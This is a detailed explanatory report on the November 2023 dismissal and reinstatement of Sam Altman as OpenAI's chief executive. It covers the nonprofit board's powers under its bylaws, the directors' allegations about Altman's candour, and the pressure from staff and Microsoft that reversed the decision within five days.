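# The Firing and Reinstatement of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

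## The board's power to dismiss Altman and the vote of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Investors and senior staff pressed for his return over the weekend, and on Monday nearly every employee signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were off the board. OpenAI announced an initial board of former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four who stayed.

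### A charity in control of a business

The four directors could dismiss Altman because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015, with a certificate of incorporation that rules out private gain for anyone. Training large AI models turned out to be very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI added a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit. This capped-profit company employed the staff, but the nonprofit's directors kept control of it.

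TechRepublic, in *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), traced the chain of entities. The nonprofit wholly owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company itself. Microsoft held a minority economic interest. A structure map from late 2022, which Fortune (2023) reviewed, shows the same division, with full governance rights for the nonprofit. So employees and investors had a claim on the profits, and the nonprofit's directors had the votes. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025.)

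Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the dismissal, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The limit on its return was high, at 100 times the initial investment according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, or $100 billion on Microsoft's first $1 billion. Yet Microsoft had no seat on the board. A backer of that size would normally ask for one and get it, the BBC observed in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, but a nonprofit board with a mission to follow did not have to give its investors a say.

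That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quotes OpenAI's charter, under which the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and an earlier OpenAI announcement that put the mission ahead of any obligation to earn a profit for investors. The directors still owed the ordinary duties of nonprofit board members. Foley & Lardner thought this combination may have complicated the decision to fire Altman. It is much harder to judge what serves humanity than what serves a company's shareholders.

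David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the general rule for nonprofit boards to the jury in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that a nonprofit has no owners, that its board oversees the officers without managing the organisation itself, and that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. By the same account, OpenAI's lawyer attacked his knowledge of AI and his ability to value OpenAI's technology, but these criticisms largely did not challenge his description of a board's job.

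Investors could still put pressure on the board without a vote. According to a separate Fortune article (2023), they could do so in public or in private, and they could cancel future funding if their contracts allowed it. Microsoft could also withhold the computing power on which OpenAI's models ran. The directors did not need investors' consent to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI for long without the money and computing power that investors supplied.

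### The six directors

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI. Altman served alongside two other co-founders, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had joined in late 2021, as Local News Matters (2026) reported from the trial.

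McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined, because its designers had "structured [it] to resist pressure from investors". The Mendocino Voice noted that this design worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Outside directors do not see a company's daily work, and they learn much of what they know about it from the chief executive. For this board, a complaint about candour could therefore be about whether it could do its job at all.

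Fortune reported that nobody on the board could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. This looks too broad, since Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had an equity stake when he left the company in 2024. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI claimed only that the independent directors held no equity. It also described a majority of the board as independent. This was true after the dismissal, when three of the four remaining directors were outsiders, but not the day before, when three of the six were.

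### What the bylaws allowed

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws that the nonprofit adopted in January 2016. Under these bylaws, the directors together form the board, which appoints and removes officers such as the chief executive. The directors are also the corporation's only "members", a position a little like that of shareholders, and the members elect and remove directors.

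Members and directors follow different rules for making decisions in writing. Members can remove a director at any time, with or without cause, by a written consent that takes effect once a majority of all members have signed it. They don't have to hold a meeting or notify anyone beforehand. The board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director signs. Otherwise it has to meet, and each director must get at least forty-eight hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post.

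A board meeting about Altman's job would therefore have required giving him two days' notice, which the directors who wanted him out were unwilling to do. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that autumn. He testified that he kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

Under the 2016 text, four of the six could still dismiss Altman in writing, in two steps. Acting as members, they first sign a consent that removes Altman and Brockman from the board. Acting as the board, the same four then sign a decision to remove Altman as chief executive and appoint someone else. This decision is unanimous because they are the only directors left. On this reading, Brockman had to leave the board along with Altman, because otherwise the board could not have dismissed Altman in writing without Brockman's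 signature.

This is an inference from the bylaws, not an explanation the directors are known to have given. They may have had other reasons for removing Brockman, about whom Sutskever had written a second critical memo. The inference also depends on how much of the 2016 text was still in force. OpenAI must have amended at least one provision, because the original bylaws cap the board at seven directors and by early 2023 there were nine. But press accounts at the time of the dismissal treated the rule on majority consent as still in force.

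### Counting the votes

In early 2023 the board had nine directors, the six already named and three who left during the year: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture investor; Shivon Zilis, a technology executive who had worked for Musk at several companies; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

Sutskever and the three independent directors had four votes, one too few to dismiss Altman on a nine-member board. A single departure would not have helped them, because a majority of eight is also five. The second departure left seven directors and lowered the majority to four, which gave them enough votes. After the third departure left six directors, a majority was still four. If any one of the four had changed sides, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job.

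In a deposition for *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what board dynamics he had been waiting for before Altman could be replaced. He answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this happened after a series of quick departures, though he could not remember exactly who had left. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but resisted the word "planning", saying that one does not plan what is not feasible. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he gave similar evidence at the trial, saying he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote.

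The testimony shows that at least one of the four saw the departures as an opportunity, but it does not show that the dismissal would have failed before a board of nine. The four would have needed one more vote, from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, and Zilis's vote, at least, is hard to predict. She considered Altman a friend, according to Local News Matters, but she also testified that several incidents during her time on the board had made her concerned about his candour.

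According to accounts from the week of the dismissal, the board's empty seats stayed unfilled because Altman and the independent directors could not agree on new members. This is plausible, because the bylaws require a majority of the members voting to elect a director, and the six directors would have divided evenly if Sutskever sided with his fellow executives. But the claim has weaker support than the rest of this story, because it comes from the press and commentary of November 2023 and not from sworn evidence.

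Altman could also have gained control of the board if Toner had left. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her possible departure with Altman in the autumn and had at one point expressed support for it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could not have forced her out, since that took four of the six votes, but she might have resigned under pressure. The three would then have been a majority of the five remaining directors, enough to elect new directors of Altman's choosing. Sutskever's vote was therefore important to both sides, since it could also allow the independent directors to remove Altman.

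### 16 and 17 November

The board seems to have decided to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026), a copy of an article in The Verge about the trial, reports that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley unanimously signed a document that day. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the reporter Keach Hagey's book, gives the same date for the vote and adds that the directors chose Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Both sources are secondhand, but they agree, and four signatures are what one would expect from the bylaws. Altman spent part of that Thursday at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco, talking about the future of AI.

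Altman found out at noon the next day. According to the account Brockman posted that evening, relayed in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), Altman joined a video call with the whole board except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that they were firing him. Toner also testified under oath that the board notified Altman by video call that Friday. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026) retells the scene from journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. In that version, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to the Formula One race, and when Sutskever told him that an announcement was imminent, he asked whether he could do anything to help.

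Fan and Nguyen, writing in a Harvard law journal, describe the call as a meeting that Brockman was not part of, and many people at the time thought his absence irregular. But if the four had signed the day before, the purpose of the call was only to tell Altman what they had already decided. Shortly afterwards, Sutskever called Brockman separately and told him that he too had lost his seat on the board.

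The public statement followed almost at once; Fortune's first story is time-stamped 12:40 in San Francisco. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director after "a deliberative review process". It said the board had found him "not consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job, and no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated, and OpenAI declined to give one when reporters asked. (Two years later, under oath, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.) Murati took over immediately, and the board began a formal search for a permanent successor.

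The announcement understated what had happened to Brockman. It said he was "stepping down as chairman" but would keep his job and report to the new chief executive. It did not say that he had also lost his seat as a director, which readers could infer only from his absence from the list of remaining directors. Brockman described it as a removal, and he resigned from the company within hours.

Microsoft got about a minute's warning of Altman's dismissal, according to press reports at the time. Other shareholders seem to have had none. An anonymous investor told Fortune that nobody had kept the investors informed. The 2016 bylaws did not require the directors to notify Microsoft or the other shareholders.

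## The directors' reasons and the evidence for them

The board's announcement gave no examples of the conduct that led to Altman's dismissal. Examples came out over the next two and a half years, first from unnamed sources in the press, then from Toner on a podcast in May 2024, and finally from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Toner testified that the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial testimony* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

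A case like this is hard to judge from outside because the directors' claim was about the overall pattern of incidents, and almost any one incident might have an innocent explanation.

### ChatGPT and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge. She said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and that she came to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board with its oversight. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports the same testimony.

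Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026). She is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree on this point.

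It is unclear how serious it was that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release online. A board does not normally approve every product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview. But these directors' main job was to see that OpenAI developed AI safely, which is hard to do without being told about public releases.

In her podcast interview, Toner also alleged that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI startup fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. Lopatto reported that he had been general partner, the role that controls a fund, only temporarily and because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity.

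This is a decent answer to the suspicion that he profited from the fund, but not to the complaint that he failed to disclose it. Directors need to know about a possible conflict of interest before they can decide whether it is harmless. Altman also confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, as Bloomberg Government reported.

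### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

Toner alleged on a podcast, among other things, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The episode with the most sworn evidence, however, concerns something he told Murati. It involved the deployment safety board (DSB), an internal OpenAI body that reviewed new models before release, and a model that Sutskever's deposition identifies as GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's flagship model at the time.

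Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. According to Peters (2026), when a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". Tokenfeed, a weaker source, reports that after this conversation with Altman, Murati contacted Jason Kwon, whom it describes as the general counsel at the time, found that his account did not match Altman's, and sent the model through the DSB. Sutskever put her screenshots about the episode into his memo, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to her about Kwon's opinion.

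Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

Murati's testimony is much better evidence than the memo because she took part in the conversation with Altman. It still does not rule out a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon. If Tokenfeed is right that she sent the model to the DSB anyway, the false statement did not lead to a skipped review.

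Altman made this statement to an executive, but the board's announcement was about his candour with directors. The two are connected because the board relied on the company's executives for what it knew about safety reviews. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman with Andrew Marantz for the New Yorker, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that people had alleged Altman had deceived some directors as well as executives about a product's safety-testing requirements.

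Toner did not think the DSB was a rigorous body to begin with. She described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash."

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a research paper that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed and relies on unnamed people familiar with the directors' thinking.

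Altman complained to Toner about the paper. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he thought regulators might read a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems. Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. Altman then spoke to some directors and suggested to them that the others agreed Toner should resign. According to one source, he told some of them that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley disputed that description of her view. The directors compared accounts and, Bloomberg's sources said, saw the conversations as part of a pattern of manipulation.

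Altman's objection to the paper was defensible. Sutskever, who voted to dismiss him a few weeks later, testified that he remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He said that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he had expressed support for Toner's departure. The directors' complaint therefore makes sense only if it was about Altman's method. A chief executive may lobby to replace a director, but if he misreports what the other directors think, they may agree to something that none of them wanted.

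During the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's sources. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason they had fired him. If the report is right, the offer is the closest Altman came to admitting any of the allegations, though people sometimes apologise in negotiations for things they don't believe they did. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the account of the conversations "significantly differs from Sam's recollection", but did not give his version.

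### The Sutskever memo

Toner testified that the board's deliberations began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns about Altman. Sutskever said he had told the three independent directors what he thought before they asked him for evidence. He believed the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked him whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever opened the resulting memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against each other. He testified that he thought the appropriate response was "Termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried it would leak.

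Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman, and Murati's review of Altman. One section alleged "subtle retaliation" by Altman after she gave him feedback. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished document, but he did not definitely remember doing so. He had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. This may overstate the time, since he could have considered Altman's removal for a year without collecting evidence throughout. In the deposition, he said the directors asked for the screenshots after their discussions with him.

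The memo exhibited at the deposition had 52 pages, while the New Yorker reported about seventy pages of memos. The larger figure probably includes the separate memo on Brockman that Sutskever also sent to the board, though nobody has confirmed this. The Brockman memo was still in dispute at the end of the deposition, when Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it. Farrow said in the radio interview that the memos had not been public before his article quoted from them. Much of what is known about the memo's text comes from that article and from the passages that lawyers read aloud to Sutskever.

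Much of the memo is about Altman setting executives against one another. One example involves Murati and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In another, her brother Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, but he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Both Amodeis had left OpenAI years before the dismissal. In a more recent example, Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had perceived that as lying, his own lawyer objected and he did not answer.

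Murati supported the general charge under oath. She testified that her concern was about Altman saying one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said, "Not always." *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she also answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

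Farrow and Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people, also looked for one decisive item and did not find it. Marantz described "a small accumulation of detailed patterns of behavior". Some of the behaviour was trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player and then being one of the worst in the office, though Altman said this was probably a joke. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which humanity's future depended. That is a large conclusion to draw from management disputes, and whether it follows depends mostly on how much power one expects the head of OpenAI to have.

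### How well the directors checked

OpenAI's lawyer spent much of her time questioning Sutskever about claims he had not verified. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him this too, and he did not check it with Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

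Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anybody had spoken to them, and he had not discussed the suggestion with the other directors. He had also named Peter Welinder as a witness, but as far as he knew, nobody on the board spoke to Welinder. Sutskever himself had not spoken to Diane Yoon, although she had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. When the lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

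These weaknesses are serious because the memo helped to get Altman fired. Sutskever said that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. But he did not take the accusations back. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and at the trial he confirmed the memo's main charge. He had little to gain from damaging OpenAI's chief executive, since he still owned a stake in the company, worth about $7 billion according to Reuters, and thought that it was probably paying his legal fees.

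Sutskever's testimony also can't establish everything the independent directors did. One of Bloomberg's sources said that several senior executives had told the board about problems with Altman, and that employees approached directors warily because they feared the consequences if he found out. The directors also had to worry about him finding out. Each extra interview would have made Altman more likely to learn of their discussions, and Sutskever believed he would then have shut them down. They chose to keep the discussions secret, which meant checking less and deciding before Altman had seen or answered the memo. Sutskever's description of the process as "rushed" is therefore fair, even though the complaints behind it had built up over a long time.

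Murati supplied most of the memo's evidence but did not support its conclusion, at least by her own later account. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Yet she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification after the dismissal. She also called her criticism "completely management related". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". Her positions don't strictly contradict each other, since one can believe that a boss is sometimes dishonest and still think that firing him would wreck the company.

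Altman replied in general terms in May 2026. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." The lawyer reminded him that former directors had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". OpenAI's lawyer later called Musk's case "character assassination".

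Altman's denial is about his intentions, so he could still have repeatedly given the directors wrong or incomplete information. The phrase "not consistently candid" does not require an intention to deceive. Farrow did not think Altman was especially Machiavellian, and he said that Altman had talked about being a people pleaser and about having changed over time. If this is right, Altman may have told people what they wanted to hear without planning to mislead them, but a board that depends on him for information would not be much better off.

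### Rival explanations

In the week of the dismissal, press reports based on unnamed sources linked it to Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning about which researchers had supposedly warned the board. Very little evidence supports this theory. It fits poorly with Toner's sworn statement that there was no single cause, and with Sutskever's memo, which was based largely on complaints about how Altman treated his executives.

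A more plausible early explanation for the dismissal was a dispute between Altman and Sutskever. Fortune (2023), citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Bloomberg, reported that the two disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. But in a memo to staff the day after the dismissal, Lightcap attributed it to "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, and ruled out malfeasance or anything to do with OpenAI's safety practices. Lightcap was not a director, but Murati's phrase "completely management related" is consistent with his account.

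Safety was part of the directors' case against Altman. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, and several of the allegations concern releases and safety reviews. But the directors' stated complaint was that they could not supervise him, which would have mattered however fast OpenAI moved. The evidence does not support a simple split between directors who wanted to slow down and a chief executive who wanted to speed up.

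The most hostile explanation comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. He emailed it to colleagues, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, on the morning of Sunday 19 November, and the email became public in *Musk v. Altman*. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) labels it as the reason the board "really" fired Altman, although Scott offered only Microsoft's "best understanding". *Why Sam Altman was fired*, published by Indian Television Dot Com, reprints his reasoning.

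Scott thought Sutskever had two grievances. The first was that the success of ChatGPT and other products had sent staff and chips to the product side, when researchers needed chips to train new models. Scott considered this tension normal and thought Altman was handling it correctly by looking for more computing power. The second grievance was personal. Altman had promoted Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main model research. Pachocki then made what Scott called "stunning progress" on a problem Sutskever had been trying to solve for years. Scott wrote that an unhappy employee in an ordinary company accepts the boss's decision or leaves. Sutskever was also a director, so he could take his case to colleagues who were "highly susceptible" to it. Scott attributed this to their inexperience and to two of them being "effective altruism folks", after the movement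 that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI.

Other sources support some of this. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October 2023 and that he later appealed to the board, and the memo has a section on Pachocki. Scott was well placed to know about the dispute over chips, since Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power. But he took no part in the board's deliberations. He said he heard of the dismissal from Murati ten to fifteen minutes before the board told Altman, whereas press reports said Microsoft had about a minute's warning. He wrote the email to help a colleague at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, with an account of events, and he did not address whether Altman had been candid.

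Scott's theory also doesn't fit the dates. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so losing responsibilities in October 2023 cannot have given him the idea, though it may well have made him readier to act. Toner also had a personal reason to want Altman gone, since he had just tried to remove her from the board. No comparable grievance has come to light for D'Angelo or McCauley. A resentful witness can still be telling the truth, and Murati, who wanted Altman to keep his job, confirmed under oath that he had told her something false about a safety review.

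## How the decision was reversed in five days

The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive before they dismissed Altman, but they told her only on Thursday night, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman*. She had less than a day to prepare to run a company of about 770 people. Sutskever, one of the directors, misjudged how employees would react to the dismissal, testifying that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way".

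### The first resignations

OpenAI's staff met at two o'clock on Friday afternoon, two hours after the board told Altman he was fired. According to press reports, Sutskever defended the decision at the meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Brockman quit that day, apparently in solidarity with Altman (Fortune, 2023). By that night, Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had also resigned. Scott wrote to his Microsoft colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

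At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent, and that she put it "even more directly than that".

Her answer had some logic, since OpenAI's charter put the duty to humanity first, and a director could think that no OpenAI was better than one that nobody could supervise. But it was a bad thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and it suggested that the directors might let it collapse. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. Toner does not seem to have wanted OpenAI destroyed. She told the Wall Street Journal in December that the dismissal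 was meant "to strengthen OpenAI", according to Fortune (2023), and she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman.

### The talks with Anthropic

Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Almost all the detail comes from Sutskever's deposition. He thought the proposal arrived on Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday. Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach.

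A second call followed with Anthropic's leadership, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever remembered them expressing excitement but also raising practical obstacles, which ended the discussions very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He recalled the other directors being "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, though he could not say for certain that anybody had argued for it.

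Press reports at the time said that Dario Amodei refused to negotiate. Sutskever described the same outcome but remembered Anthropic being more interested. He was under oath, but he was recalling a plan he had disliked two years earlier.

He did not know what the practical obstacles were, but Microsoft would have been an obvious one. GeekWire found a June 2019 OpenAI memo under which Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger. The limited partners voted in proportion to how much they had invested, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of their money, so it had an effective veto. Although Microsoft could not stop the nonprofit board from firing Altman, it could probably have blocked the board from handing the business to a competitor.

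OpenAI's lawyer raised personal connections between the two companies in the deposition. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Holden Karnofsky, who was also associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's link. These connections might explain why a conversation could start so quickly, but they are not evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to arrange a merger, and Sutskever said the proposal came after the dismissal.

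### Microsoft prepares a home for the staff

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had not known about the dismissal in advance, Courthouse News reported. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, he sent Altman a text to see whether they could speak. Altman answered that he was on the phone with the directors just then, so Nadella asked him to ring back afterwards and said he had "one idea."

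That evening Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and would file it when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman answered "kk."

Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. Microsoft was preparing to match the employees' pay and their unvested equity, the shares they had been promised but had not yet earned. Employees who resign normally give up unvested equity, so a threat by hundreds of people to quit at once is hard to believe unless someone else will make up the loss.

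The offer also protected Microsoft, which had built products on OpenAI's models. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave for Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he said he had offered the jobs because employees were planning to quit en masse, according to California Insider. The staff cited Microsoft's offer when they threatened to quit. Both accounts can be true, because some employees were already talking on Friday about resigning, before Microsoft made its offer, and the offer then made it much easier for the rest to join them.

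Witnesses differed over how hard Nadella pushed for Altman's return. McCauley recalled from a discussion with Nadella that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been", but Nadella testified that he never demanded reinstatement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Nadella hardly needed to demand it if, as Kahn (2023) argued on the weekend of the firing in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, he held the "trump cards" even without a seat on the board.

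### Failed negotiations and a new interim chief executive

According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. Altman insisted that everyone who had supported his removal should leave the board. The New Yorker later reported that he worked at his San Francisco house to plan his return, with help from Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the communications consultant Chris Lehane.

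OpenAI's investors also pushed for Altman's return. Press reports named Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital among them, and said investors had drawn up a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor. The investors could not appoint directors, but they had influence because OpenAI still needed their money.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Bloomberg reported at the time that Murati, Kwon and Lightcap, the senior executives still in place, were pushing for a new board. Altman's side also wanted the directors to clear him of wrongdoing, which would have meant withdrawing their stated reason for firing him two days earlier.

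The texts exhibited in *Musk v. Altman* show the talks failing. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages over fourteen hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning by Field's account. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". While Murati was meeting the directors, Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." (The exchange inspired countless memes during the trial, Fortune (2026) reported.)

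Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati told him the directors did not want him there. He offered to walk away if it would help. She wrote that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and that they wanted to appoint someone else that night. Altman was surprised, saying the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". When he asked who the new person was, Murati called the replacement a "rando twitch guy". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also quotes this line from the trial evidence.

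Field puts this part of the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That is probably not San Francisco time, because by Sunday night the board had named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new chief executive. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, had reportedly turned the job down.

The directors issued a statement that Sunday saying the board "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to the statement. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Until a few hours before, Microsoft had reportedly been trying to get them reinstated at OpenAI. Fortune (2023) wrote that the hiring would probably protect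 Microsoft's share price when the market opened.

### Murati's part

Murati was interim chief executive for about two days. By Sunday she had told Altman what was said in a private meeting and hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". She had also rehired Altman and, when he asked, told him that D'Angelo knew. An interim chief executive might hire him back as an employee, but under the bylaws only the board could make him chief executive again. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return* (2026), the board replaced her when she moved to bring him back.

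Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal, and had shown no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor in it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and failed to see that her own support would have done so.

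The complaint about Murati's silence is fair, but the directors' plan also had a weakness, because it relied on the public support of an executive who had not agreed to give it and who says she never wanted Altman removed. They had asked for her evidence through Sutskever and seem to have assumed she would defend the conclusion they drew from it.

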